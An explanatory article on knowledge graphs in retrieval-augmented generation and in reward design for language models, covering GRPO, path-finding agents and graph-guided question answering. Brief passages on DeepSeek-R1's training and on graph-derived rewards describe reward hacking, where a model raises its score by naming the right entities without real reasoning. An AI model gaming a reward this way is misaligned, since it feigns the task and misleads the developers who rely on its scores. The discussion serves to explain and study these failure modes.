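# Knowledge graphs in retrieval and in reward modelling for language models

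## Knowledge graphs, retrieval and rewards

A knowledge graph is a store of facts in which nodes represent entities, such as people, cities, diseases or drugs, and named links between them represent relations. The term dates back to at least 1972, but its present use began in 2012, when Google announced its Knowledge Graph. Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and many other companies followed with their own. Researchers still dispute the definition. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) uses an inclusive definition, counting any graph of data intended to gather and convey knowledge of the real world.

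Large language models have given these graphs two new uses. A system built around such a model can look up facts in a graph while answering a question, which is a form of retrieval. Developers can also use a graph during training to write practice questions and score the model's answers. Scoring answers makes the graph part of the reward, the number that determines which answers training encourages.

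### Triples, paths and hops

A triple is one fact in a graph, written in the order (head entity, relation, tail entity). The survey *Domain-specific Knowledge Graphs* (2020) gives the example of Tim Berners-Lee, "has invented" and WWW. Five triples make up the small graph that serves as the running example from here on:

- (Marie Curie, married to, Pierre Curie)
- (Pierre Curie, born in, Paris)
- (Paris, capital of, France)
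- (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw)
- (Warsaw, capital of, Poland)

A path is a chain of triples, each starting where the last one ended, and a hop is one triple in it. For example, answering "Marie Curie's husband was born in the capital of which country?" takes three hops from Marie Curie. "Married to" leads to Pierre Curie, "born in" leads to Paris, and "capital of" leads to France. The graph also has a shorter path from Marie Curie, in which "born in" leads to Warsaw and "capital of" leads to Poland. Both of these relations appear in the question, so a program that overlooks the word "husband" will reach a plausible wrong answer.

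Graphs are easy to extend, because a new fact needs only a new link, but they are also easy to leave incomplete. Hogan and colleagues point out that graphs represent missing information by omitting the link, so a program reading the graph cannot tell a false statement from one that nobody has entered. A single fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" fits in a triple, but a general statement such as "all capitals are cities" needs a rule on top of the graph, from which software can derive that Paris is a city.

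How far to trust a knowledge graph depends partly on who or what built it. A curated graph is one that people have built or checked. The best-known general example is Wikidata, which is built by volunteers, and a similar example in medicine is the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS). An extracted graph is one that software, now often a language model, has built from documents. The distinction is not always sharp, since software extracted the general-purpose graph DBpedia from Wikipedia pages written by volunteers.

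Extraction is fast and works on any collection of text. In *HippoRAG* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2024), a language model extracted 107,448 distinct triples from 11,656 passages. It had no schema (a fixed list of permitted entity types and relations), so it could name the same thing in several ways. "Marie Curie" and "Madame Curie" could become separate nodes with separate facts. The system therefore linked names that a second program rated as near-synonyms. A curated graph avoids much of this problem but requires human labour.

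### Retrieval and the fact that the question does not name

A language model keeps what it has learned in its parameters, the many numbers that training adjusts. Facts stored this way are hard to inspect or change. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, proposed fetching relevant text and having the model write its answer from that text. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about 100 words. One neural network turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that related texts lie close together, and another did the same for the question. The system fetched the passages whose vectors best matched the question's vector (five or ten of them during training) and gave them to the language model with the question. Retrieval-augmented generation is now the general name for this approach. Below, plain retrieval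 means fetching the text passages most similar to the question, without using a graph.

Similarity is a poor guide when the question doesn't name the person or thing that the needed passage is about. Suppose a collection holds one passage for each of the five Curie triples. The question mentions Marie Curie, a birthplace, a country and a capital, so the passages about her birth in Warsaw and about Warsaw's status as a capital fit it well. The passage that records Pierre Curie's birth in Paris fits less well, since the question names neither him nor the city. The passage about Paris and France competes with passages about every other capital. Current language models know this answer without looking anything up, but the problem does arise for a rare disease or a company's internal records.

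Qi, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Answering Complex Open-domain Questions Through Iterative Query Generation*, measured how much a missing name hinders retrieval. One of their examples asks which novel by *Armada*'s author Steven Spielberg will film. The question does not name the author, Ernest Cline, and searching for its words does not easily find him. They searched 5.2 million Wikipedia introductions for the two documents needed to answer each question in HotpotQA, a standard test set. They compared the top ten results for the original question with the top five for each of two tailored queries, the second of which could use a name found in the first document. The tailored queries improved recall, the share of needed documents found, by 6.68% for the first document and 49.09% for the second. A procedure that already knew the right documents generated these queries, so the figures are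 an upper bound on what better searching could achieve. Even so, most of the gain was for the document that the question describes only indirectly.

The same failure persists with much stronger tools. *BridgeRAG* (Bacellar, 2026) gives the example of a question about the spouse of the actor who played the Terminator. A language model that rates passages against the question alone gives a higher rating to one about the film. When it is also given a passage about Arnold Schwarzenegger, it rates the one about Maria Shriver higher. On a test set with four types of question, this extra context raised the share of needed passages among the top five by 2.55 percentage points for one type and by almost nothing for the other three. On another test set, MuSiQue, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. The missing name is therefore a problem only for some questions, and Bacellar eased it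 without a graph.

Graph retrieval offers a different remedy, which is to fetch facts, paths or passages by following links. In *Graph-Based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bonifati, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe the common pattern, in which the system adds nodes, links, larger pieces of the graph or associated text to the model's input beside the question. For the Curie question, a program finds the node for Marie Curie, who is named in the question, and follows the "married to" link to Pierre Curie, whom the question doesn't mention. Each hop supplies the name needed for the next one. Plain retrieval has no such links to follow because, as Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues observe, it encodes every passage in isolation.

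To follow a path through the graph, the program must still match "husband" to a relation labelled "married to" and choose among the links at each node, which may number in the hundreds in a real graph. If nobody has entered Pierre Curie's birthplace, the program can't complete the second hop.

### Where rewards come from

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. What the model learns therefore depends heavily on where the reward comes from.

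For open-ended requests the usual source is human preference. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, sets out the standard procedure. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model, typically a language model with a small added layer that outputs a single score, to reproduce those choices. If the preferred answer scores *a* and the rejected one scores *b*, the probability that the reward model assigns to the human choice is

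1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)).

Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, which is 0.31 here and would be 1.31 if the scores were swapped. Only the difference between the scores matters, so 102 and 101 would give the same probability. The score ranks answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. It does not measure whether they are true, so a fluent paragraph that gives the wrong answer, "Poland", might well outscore a short correct answer, "France".

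The AI company DeepSeek encountered limits of learned reward models while training the system described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For general requests, it used a reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by an earlier DeepSeek model instead of people. It used this reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because longer exposure could lead to reward hacking, in which the language model raises its training score without doing better at what the score should measure. DeepSeek chose not to use learned reward models for mathematics, code and logic.

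For mathematics and programming, DeepSeek-R1 was trained with rewards that a simple program can check. The model had to put its answer to a mathematics problem in a set format, such as a box, and the program compared it with the known result. A compiler and a set of test cases checked its code. The model also earned a reward for keeping its reasoning between fixed markers. An experimental version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had no supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, even though the rewards did not assess the individual reasoning steps.

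Such a reward, which depends only on the final answer, is an outcome reward. A model can receive it in full even when its reasoning is wrong. For example, a model might write that Pierre Curie was born in Lyon, that Lyon is the capital of France, and that the answer is therefore France. Both steps are false, but the final answer is correct. A process reward also scores the intermediate steps. Lambert describes process reward models that learn from labels at the end of each step, commonly +1 for correct, 0 for neutral and −1 for incorrect.

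Those labels do not necessarily reflect whether a step helps answer the question. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" earns a point because it is correct, even though it does not help. A path reward, which is a training score for how far the model's reasoning matches a path in the graph, could distinguish this step from a useful one, since Warsaw is not on the path to France. Some designs add answer gating, which gives the model the reward for its reasoning only when the final answer is correct.

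### How GRPO turns scores into training

A reward changes nothing until some method uses it to adjust the model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is a widespread choice. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. It samples several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the yardstick:

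advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose a model answers the Curie question four times, once with "France" and three times with "Poland". An automatic checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes the words of the right answer more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. It also limits the size of each adjustment and penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy.

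*OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the size of the group and on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing by three instead of four when computing the variance would change the advantages above to +1.5 and −0.5. Real runs use larger groups, with 64 answers per question in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*. *OR Else* also describes Dr. GRPO, a later correction for a bias in the original method that can favour longer answers.

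When all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that question. Lambert reports that many developers therefore filter questions before training, keeping those that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. The same constraint on difficulty applies to training questions written from a graph.

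A path reward can help when all four answers in a group are wrong. If the reasoning in one of them correctly includes Pierre Curie and Paris before the first error, the path reward would put that answer above the group average. Answer gating removes that help, because wrong answers then get no reward for their reasoning. The choice is between learning from partial success and giving no reward to reasoning that ends in error.

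*DeepSeekMath* also includes a version of GRPO for process rewards. It scores every step and gives each word the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps, so the scores of later steps also affect how earlier steps are rewarded.

### Why medicine and law lack cheap checkers

Mathematics and programming suit this kind of training because checking an answer takes very little computation. A program can compare two numbers or run a test suite millions of times without examining how the model reached its answer. Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, add that in these fields the reasoning steps are clear and the ground truth is unambiguous.

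Medical reasoning is harder to check automatically than code, because it can't be compiled and run. One of their examples describes a 58-year-old man with flushing, diarrhoea, wheezing, a tumour in the small intestine that has spread to the liver, and low levels of antibodies in his blood. The question is which mechanism best explains the low antibodies. With four options and an answer key, a program can mark the final choice, but an expert must first write the question and the key. The key covers only the letter chosen, so somebody with medical training would have to read the model's reasoning, for every answer in every group, to judge whether it connected tumour, diarrhoea and protein loss correctly. Law has a similar difficulty, since whether a precedent covers a new set of facts is often what is in dispute.

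A knowledge graph could supply questions, answers and intermediate checks together. A program follows a path through the graph, and a language model turns the path into a question. The last entity is the answer, and the triples along the path list the facts that sound reasoning should mention. For example, three triples linking Marie Curie to Pierre Curie, Pierre Curie to Paris, and Paris to France produce a question about the country where her husband was born. The answer is "France", and the intermediate checks are Pierre Curie and Paris. Kansal and Jha used a UMLS-based graph this way to produce 24,660 training questions. They think the method could extend to any field that a graph can represent, from organic chemistry to case law, but their own experiments cover only medicine.

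Comparing an answer with a knowledge graph tests whether the two agree, so the check is only as reliable as the graph. A model may also reason correctly along a path other than the chosen one and miss the reward. Reward hacking is possible too, because a model may mention the right entities without connecting them. A legal graph could easily record that one judgment overruled another, but the reasons a judge should extend a ruling to a new case are much harder to write as triples.

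### Online and offline use

A knowledge graph is used online if the system consults it while answering, and offline if it is used only in training, to make questions or compute rewards. Kansal and Jha use the graph offline.

| | Online use | Offline use |
|---|---|---|
| When does reading take place? | During each answer | During training only |
| Who or what reads the graph? | The language model, or a search program that hands it the results | The developers' programs for writing questions and computing rewards |
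| What follows when a fact changes? | Correct the triple, or process the changed document again; the next answer can use the new fact | Correct the triple, redo the questions and rewards that depended on it, and train the model again |

Some papers use "online" and "offline" differently. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues call building their graph "offline indexing" and searching it "online retrieval". Their whole system counts as online use under the definition above, because it needs the graph when it answers.

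The largest practical difference is in the last row of the table. Lewis and colleagues tested how well changing the source can replace retraining, using text passages instead of triples. They listed 82 world leadership positions that changed holders between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked their system who held each one. With a Wikipedia index from the matching year, it answered 70% correctly for the 2016 leaders and 68% for the 2018 leaders. With the other year's index, accuracy fell to 12% and 4% respectively. The model stayed the same throughout, so replacing the index alone updated most of what it answered correctly.

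A model trained offline has no index that can be replaced when the graph is corrected. If the graph had wrongly given Lyon as Pierre Curie's birthplace, the error would have entered the questions and rewards and could have passed into the model's parameters, which correcting the triple would not change. However, the trained model needs no graph, search program or extra time for lookups.

Online use also does not guarantee that an answer comes from the source. On one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues found that when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, their system was still right 11.8% of the time, because the model drew on its own parameters. A correct answer from a system with a graph is therefore weak evidence that the graph was responsible, and a fair test has to compare the same model with and without the graph.

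Developers can also combine the two uses by training a model with rewards from a graph that the model still consults after training. This makes it even harder to distinguish what the model has learned from what it looks up, especially when the test questions come from the same graph.

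## Agents rewarded for finding paths (2017–2018)

Researchers applied reinforcement learning to knowledge graphs before they had large language models to train. The agents of 2017 and 2018 were small neural networks that did not generate text. An agent started at one node and repeatedly chose a link to follow, and a program rewarded it based on where it ended up.

The task was link prediction, or supplying a triple that the graph lacks. Nickel, Murphy and colleagues (2015) define it in *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* as predicting whether a link exists, or how probable it is. They report that Freebase, a large general-purpose graph, had no birthplace for 71% of the people in it, although its rules required one.

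To test a system, researchers hide some known triples and ask the system for the tail entity, as in (Paris, capital of, ?). The system ranks the candidates. A common measure is the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so first place counts as 1 and fourth place as 0.25.

The main alternatives to path-finding agents were embedding models, which give every entity and relation a vector and compute how plausible a triple is from its three vectors. An embedding model can rate (Paris, capital of, France) without following any links, but it offers no chain of facts to support the rating. A path provides that chain. For example, a path linking Pierre Curie to Paris as his birthplace, and Paris to France as its capital, supports the conclusion that France is his country of birth.

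### DeepPath: both ends known

Xiong, Hoang and Wang (2017), in *DeepPath*, were the first to use reinforcement learning to find such paths. They trained a separate agent for each relation. For "country of birth", the training examples would be pairs such as Pierre Curie and France, and the agent would look for chains of relations that join them. Its input was the vector of the current entity and the difference between that vector and the target's. At each step it chose from all the relations in the graph. NELL-995, a graph of facts that software extracted from the web, had 400, counting each relation in both directions. If the current entity had no link of the chosen kind, the agent stayed where it was and received a penalty.

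With so many options, trial and error alone found no useful paths even after long training. Xiong and colleagues therefore began with supervised training on paths from an ordinary graph search. Such a search favours short paths, so they made it pass through a randomly chosen node on the way. Only then did they train the agent with a weighted sum of three rewards:

- **Reaching the target:** +1 if the path arrives, −1 if it does not.
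- **Short paths:** 1 divided by the number of hops.
- **Varied paths:** minus the average cosine similarity between the new path's vector and those of the paths already found. A near-copy of the earlier paths gets close to −1, and an unrelated path gets about 0.

The path "born in" followed by "capital of" leads from Pierre Curie to France in two hops, so before weighting it would receive a reward of 1 for reaching France and 0.5 for its length.

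A simple linear model then ranked candidate answers by which of the learned chains connected them to the question's entity. On NELL-995, DeepPath reached a mean average precision (a ranking score with a maximum of 1) of 0.796, compared with 0.789 for the embedding model TransR and 0.675 for the Path-Ranking Algorithm, an older method that collects paths by random walks. On FB15K-237, a sample of Freebase, DeepPath scored 0.572, the Path-Ranking Algorithm 0.541 and TransR 0.540. DeepPath also needed far fewer paths than the Path-Ranking Algorithm, about 20 per relation against 137. For "film written by", however, it found only four paths and scored 0.457, below the older method's 0.601. Xiong and colleagues did not test the three rewards separately, so how much each contributed is unclear.

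### MINERVA: the answer hidden

An agent that needs the target as input can look for evidence that a proposed fact is true, but it can't find an unknown answer. *Go for a Walk and Arrive at the Answer* (Das, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2017) removed the target from the input. Its agent, MINERVA, receives only the question's entity, the relation asked about, and the path it has taken so far.

Given the query (Pierre Curie, country of birth, ?), MINERVA starts at Pierre Curie and chooses among the links at that node, including reversed ones. A neural network gives each link a probability, and the agent samples one, say "born in". At Paris it does the same and might choose "capital of". The number of steps is fixed, usually at two or three, so the agent can also stay where it is, which is useful once it has reached France. The reversed links let it undo a wrong step. At the end, it receives an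 outcome reward of 1 if it is at the right answer and 0 otherwise.

MINERVA is trained with REINFORCE, an older relative of GRPO. It makes 20 walks for each training example, and the update favours the choices made in walks that did better than a running average of past rewards, with an added term to encourage variety. *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2025) notes that all-or-nothing rewards often made learning slow or kept it from reaching the best result.

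A single MINERVA model for all relations did better than DeepPath's separate models on at least nine of ten relations from NELL-995. It was also faster than a simple embedding model, taking 63 seconds on one test set instead of 211, because it examined only the links along its route and did not rank every entity in the graph. Removing the model's memory of its route lowered the share of questions with the right answer ranked first by 27 percentage points on Kinship, a small graph of family relations.

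On FB15K-237, MINERVA scored well below the embedding model ConvE, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.293 against 0.410. Das and colleagues found that few kinds of path recur often in that graph, which leaves little to generalise from. They also pointed to the 54% of validation queries that have many right answers, such as who plays a given instrument. Each such query is scored on one particular player, and the agent may have a path only to the others.

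### A right answer that scores zero

Questions with several answers also cause trouble during training. If (Paris, capital of, France) is deleted from the Curie graph, none of the four remaining triples leads to France, so no agent can get there. A real graph would usually have other routes, so this example adds (Paris, located in, France) and, for the region around the city, (Paris, capital of, Île-de-France).

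The second fact yields a training query, (Paris, capital of, ?). One agent follows "located in" and stops at France. That answer is correct, since Paris is the capital of both the country and the region. But the program that computes the reward looks for (Paris, capital of, France), doesn't find it, and gives 0. Another agent goes back through Pierre and Marie Curie to Warsaw, which is wrong, and also gets 0, so training treats the two answers the same.

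Lin, Socher and Xiong identified this false-negative problem in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Graph Reasoning with Reward Shaping* (2018). When MINERVA trained on one of several recorded answers to a query, it ruled out the others as places to stop, but this safeguard can't cover answers that nobody has recorded.

Their remedy was to ask an embedding model for a second opinion wherever the graph has no entry. If *s* is the starting entity, *r* the relation asked about and *e* the entity where the agent stops, the reward is

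R = R_b + (1 − R_b) × *f*(*s*, *r*, *e*).

R_b is the old reward, 1 if the graph contains the triple and 0 if not, and *f* is the embedding model's estimate that the triple is true. For Île-de-France, R_b is 1, so the second term is 0 and the reward is 1. If the embedding model's estimates were 0.8 for France and 0.05 for Warsaw, the agent would receive 0.8 for stopping at France and 0.05 for stopping at Warsaw. Lin and colleagues trained the embedding model beforehand and kept it fixed while the agent learned.

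That model was trained on the same incomplete graph, so its estimate is an informed guess. Because the reward now depends partly on that estimate, the agent can gain reward from the model's mistakes.

This technique's name, reward shaping, comes from a stricter method. As *The Mechanism Matters* (2026) explains, Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one kind of added reward can change how fast an agent learns but not which behaviour is best. That method assigns each state a value and rewards the agent only for the change in value from step to step. Lin and colleagues' formula lacks this guarantee because it gives the agent the estimate as a reward at the end of the walk, so a bad estimate can make a wrong answer worth seeking.

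### Lucky paths and blocked links

The opposite error is to reward a worthless path. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, the agent has to find where Barack Obama was born. It goes from Obama to John McCain by "endorsed by", from McCain to the United States by "lives in", and from there to Hawaii by a reversed "located in". Hawaii is correct, so the agent receives a reward of 1, although the path gives no evidence of Obama's birthplace. Paths that reach the correct answer by chance usually outnumber sound ones, so the agent tends to find them first, and each reward makes it more likely to take them again.

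Lin and colleagues' countermeasure, action dropout, blocks each available link with probability α at every step of a training walk, and the agent chooses mainly among the rest. An agent that has settled on a path it found early by luck then repeatedly finds that path blocked and has to try other routes. The best α depended on how dense the graph was. It was 0.95 for a small extract of the medical graph UMLS, whose entities average about 39 links each, and 0.1 for WN18RR, a graph of word meanings whose entities average about two.

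### What the benchmarks showed

The mean reciprocal rank on FB15K-237 rose from MINERVA's 0.293 to 0.407 with both changes and ConvE as the embedding model. On UMLS it rose from 0.825 to 0.940, though part of that gain may not come from these changes, because the MINERVA figure is for a version without entity vectors. On WN18RR and NELL-995 the agent barely improved on MINERVA. ConvE alone still scored higher than the agent on four of the five graphs, including 0.435 on FB15K-237 in Lin and colleagues' own run.

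Their ablations, which removed one change at a time, are a cleaner test. The figures are mean reciprocal ranks on development data, the questions set aside for tuning.

| Graph | Both changes | Without the embedding model's partial score | Without random blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMLS | 0.730 | 0.677 | 0.613 |
| Kinship | 0.750 | 0.665 | 0.654 |
| FB15K-237 | 0.382 | 0.351 | 0.310 |
| WN18RR | 0.438 | 0.457 | 0.391 |
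| NELL-995 | 0.788 | 0.784 | 0.761 |

Random blocking helped on every graph, usually by more than the partial score did. The partial score helped on the three densest graphs. On FB15K-237, removing it lowered performance by 13% on relations that typically have several answers and by 3% on those with one, as one would expect if unrecorded answers were the problem. On NELL-995, however, the partial score hurt performance on relations with several answers, and on WN18RR it hurt performance overall. Lin and colleagues suggested that ConvE, which is relatively weak on WN18RR, was adding noise, but a slightly weaker embedding model improved the results there, and they did not resolve the discrepancy.

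Missing triples distorted the measurements too. Lin and colleagues kept the test triples hidden while tuning the system, so some correct predictions counted as errors. When they scored the same system against the complete graph, its UMLS score rose from 0.730 to 0.951.

Neither remedy made the paths trustworthy. Lv, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Is Multi-Hop Reasoning Really Explainable?*, labelled paths from Lin and colleagues' agent by hand and judged more than 60% of them unreasonable. In one case, the agent correctly predicted that the actor Chuck Connors had died of natural causes, but its path relied on the fact that he died in Los Angeles, which is not evidence of how he died. They also tested AnyBURL, a program that extracts general rules from a graph without reinforcement learning. On a graph drawn from Wikidata, AnyBURL put the right answer first 45.9% of the time, against 41.8%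 for the best path-finding agent, and its paths were more reasonable overall.

Other methods have since overtaken these agents at filling gaps in graphs. *Query Entity-Oriented Graph Neural Networks for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) reports that graph neural networks, which pass information along many links at once, generally do better than path-based methods. *A\*Net* (2022) attributes a similar advantage to combining many paths instead of selecting one, as a walking agent does.

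Researchers still use this design. Mikhaylov, Konoplev and colleagues (2026), in *RANGER*, trained a small graph-walking agent with GRPO and compared a MINERVA-style reward with one from a language model, which judged whether the facts collected on the walk supported the answer. On 150 HotpotQA questions, a question-answering system using the agent scored 0.697 with the language model's reward and 0.677 with the MINERVA-style reward, a difference of about three questions. With a smaller language model as judge, the agent did worse than an ordinary graph search. They made the training questions by hiding triples, and they note that some questions had no solution because the graph held no other evidence for the hidden fact. Gao, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward on Path*, point out that the lucky-path problem also affects language models that learn to search graphs.

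DeepPath and MINERVA showed that an agent can search a graph and be scored against the same graph. A missing fact can therefore block a path and also cause a correct answer to be penalised. Kansal and Jha's medical model avoids only the first problem, because it doesn't search a graph but was trained with rewards derived from one.

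## Language models that follow a curated graph (2023–2024)

The path-finding agents of 2017 and 2018 had to learn from rewards which links to follow. A large language model can already match "husband" in a question to "married to" in a graph. From 2023, researchers used this ability to answer ordinary written questions using existing graphs, mainly Freebase and Wikidata. All the designs below are cases of online use.

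Most of the experiments used two sets of questions that can be answered from Freebase. WebQuestionsSP (WebQSP) has 4,737 questions that need one or two hops, and Complex WebQuestions (CWQ) has 34,699 that need up to four. The usual score is the hit rate, the share of questions for which at least one correct answer appears in the response.

### Entity linking

A system has to find the nodes for the things a question names before it can follow a link. This step is called entity linking, and Li, Miao and Li (2024), in *Simple Is Effective*, call the resulting nodes topic entities. For example, "Marie Curie" should lead to the node for the physicist, not to one for a film or a street named after her.

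Retrieving facts about the wrong entity undermines every later step. Mavromatis and Karypis (2024), in *GNN-RAG*, describe a question about Erin Brockovich as a film character. A competing system retrieved facts about the real person instead, so it could not reach the answer.

Some systems prompt the language model to pick out the names. Others use a dedicated linking program, as a later version of the first design below does, according to *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (2025). Some experiments skip this step. For example, *Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the questions come with their entities already linked, so its scores do not include linking errors.

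### Think-on-Graph: a choice at every hop

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Think-on-Graph*, have a language model steer a beam search, which extends several partial paths at once and keeps only the best few. The number it keeps is the width of the beam. Each hop has five steps:

1. A program lists the relations attached to the current entities, in both directions.
2. The language model scores these relations and keeps the best.
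3. The program looks up the entities to which they lead.
4. The language model scores these entities and keeps the best.
5. The language model judges whether the paths contain enough to answer the question. If they do, it answers. If not, the search goes on.

If the paths are still insufficient after the last permitted hop, the model answers from its own parameters.

The Curie question was "Marie Curie's husband was born in the capital of which country?" To give the search something to discard, suppose the graph also holds (Marie Curie, field of work, chemistry) and (Pierre Curie, field of work, physics). With a width of two, and leaving out links that go back the way the search came, a successful run looks like this:

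| Hop | Candidates | Kept | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | From Marie Curie: married to, born in, field of work | Married to → Pierre Curie; born in → Warsaw | Field of work |
| 2 | From Pierre Curie: born in, field of work. From Warsaw: capital of | Born in → Paris; capital of → Poland | Field of work |
| 3 | From Paris: capital of. From Poland: nothing | Capital of → France | The path to Poland, which has no link onward |

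The risk of error is highest after the second hop. One of the two paths already ends in a country, so the model could classify the evidence as sufficient and answer "Poland".

With a width of *N* and *D* hops, the method needs at most 2*ND* + *D* + 1 calls to the language model. Each hop takes up to *N* calls for each of the two scoring steps and one call for a judgement, and the final answer takes one more. Sun and colleagues set both *N* and *D* to three, which gives a maximum of 22 calls. Many searches stop early, and Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024) measured an average of 11.6 calls on WebQSP in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*.

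Think-on-Graph requires no training. With GPT-4 it scored 82.6% on WebQSP and 69.5% on CWQ, while GPT-4 reasoning without a graph scored 67.3% and 46.0%. (Another table in the paper gives 67.6% for CWQ and credits the 69.5% to a simplified variant.)

Accuracy depended heavily on keeping several paths open. In tests on samples of 1,000 questions, following only the most plausible path lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 46.1% on WebQSP and from 58.8% to 30.1% on CWQ. A search with one path cannot recover from an early misjudgement. Replacing the model with a text-similarity program for scoring cut the maximum number of calls to four, but lowered accuracy to 66.3% on WebQSP and 51.7% on CWQ.

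### RoG: a plan before the search

*Reasoning on Graphs* (RoG) replaces the repeated choices with a plan. For the Curie question, the language model would write "married to → born in → capital of" before receiving any facts from the graph. A program then starts at Marie Curie and retrieves every path that fits the plan. This includes the path through Pierre Curie and Paris to France, but not the one through Warsaw, which does not fit. The language model then uses the retrieved paths to answer. In practice, it writes three plans for each question in case one is wrong.

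Relations change less often than facts do. If somebody corrects Pierre Curie's birthplace, the same plan retrieves the new one.

To write a usable plan, the model has to know the names of the graph's relations, and Freebase has about 20,000 relations. Luo and colleagues therefore used supervised fine-tuning to teach the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to write plans. Their example plans were the shortest paths in the graph between the entity in each training question and the answer. They also trained the model to answer from retrieved paths. RoG calls the model twice, once to plan and once to answer. It scored 85.7% on WebQSP and 62.6% on CWQ.

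The plans accounted for much of this. On WebQSP, removing them lowered F1, a score that penalises both wrong and missing answers, from 70.8 to 49.7. Using randomly chosen paths instead lowered it further, to 35.2. On CWQ, random paths did slightly better than no paths, with 37.6 against 33.8.

Shortest paths are convenient training examples, but supervised training on them can run into the lucky-path problem again, because a path can reach the right answer through relations that don't match the question. Suppose the graph also contains (Marie Curie, citizen of, France). The shortest path from Marie Curie to the answer "France" is then a single hop that ignores her husband, and training would present "citizen of" as a good plan for a question about his birthplace. Gao and colleagues give a similar example, in which the path "nationality" reaches the right answer to a question that calls for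 "sibling → nationality". They raise the same objection to the training of GCR and SubgraphRAG, described below.

### GCR: only paths that exist

RoG's model can write a plan that matches nothing in the graph. Graph-constrained Reasoning (GCR), from the same lead author, prevents this by restricting what the model can write.

A program first collects every path within a set number of hops from the question's entity and writes each one out as text. It stores them in a trie, a tree in which texts that begin alike share a branch. The language model then writes a path one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each possible next token, the system multiplies the model's probability by

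*C* = 1 if some stored path continues with that token, and 0 otherwise.

If the model has written "Pierre Curie was born in" and gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.6 and "Paris" 0.3, the constraint reduces the probability of "Lyon" to zero and keeps "Paris" as an option.

With a limit of three hops, and following links forwards only, the enlarged Curie graph yields seven paths. The route to France looks like this:

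| Path so far | Permitted continuations | Blocked, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie | Married to, born in, field of work | Sister of |
| Marie Curie → married to → Pierre Curie | Born in, field of work | Died in |
| … → Pierre Curie → born in | Paris | Lyon |
| … → Paris | Capital of | Located in |
| … → Paris → capital of | France | Italy |

The trie excludes only paths that are not in the graph. GCR chooses among the remaining paths with a beam search that uses the model's own probabilities. With a beam of two, a good model would drop "field of work" at both of the first two hops and end with the paths to France and Poland. Luo and colleagues used a beam of ten, which would keep all seven paths.

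When a path is complete, the constraint no longer applies and the model generates a proposed answer. A second, general-purpose language model takes all the paths and proposed answers and produces the final answer. In the Curie example, the second model has to identify that the path to Poland concerns Marie Curie's own birthplace.

With the standard limit of two hops, the trie would not contain the path to France, and the only path ending in a country would be the wrong one. On WebQSP, however, raising the limit to three or four hops added noise and lowered the score.

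GCR makes two calls because one call can generate all ten paths in parallel. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to write the paths and left the second model unchanged. With GPT-4o-mini as the second model, GCR scored 92.2% on WebQSP and 75.8% on CWQ.

*Decoding on Graphs* (2024) applies a similar constraint one triple at a time. It starts with the triples that include the question's entity and updates the set of permitted triples after each choice, so it needs no list of complete paths.

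### SubgraphRAG and GNN-RAG: a small scorer

Sorting through triples with a language model takes a lot of compute, so SubgraphRAG, the system in *Simple Is Effective*, uses a small neural network instead. A text encoder turns the question and every entity and relation into vectors, and the graph's vectors can be computed in advance. The network scores the triples near the topic entity in parallel, combining the vectors of the question, head, relation and tail to estimate how likely each triple is to be relevant. SubgraphRAG then passes the 100 highest-scoring triples to a language model, which answers the question in a single call.

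The network also needs each triple's position relative to the topic entity. Li and colleagues give the topic entity a value of 1 and every other node 0. In each round, every node takes the average value of the nodes that point to it, and a separate set of values travels against the links. For the Curie question, a value of 1 reaches Pierre Curie and Warsaw in the first round, Paris and Poland in the second, and France in the third. Together, the values from these rounds encode how far each node is from the topic entity and in which direction.

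The triples SubgraphRAG selects do not have to form a path. For example, it could pass on all five of the original Curie triples, which cover the routes to both France and Poland, and let the language model connect them. A capable model benefits from receiving more triples, but Llama 3.1 8B became less accurate as their number grew. With GPT-4o and 200 triples, SubgraphRAG scored 90.9% on WebQSP and 67.5% on CWQ. Only the small network needed training, again on shortest paths.

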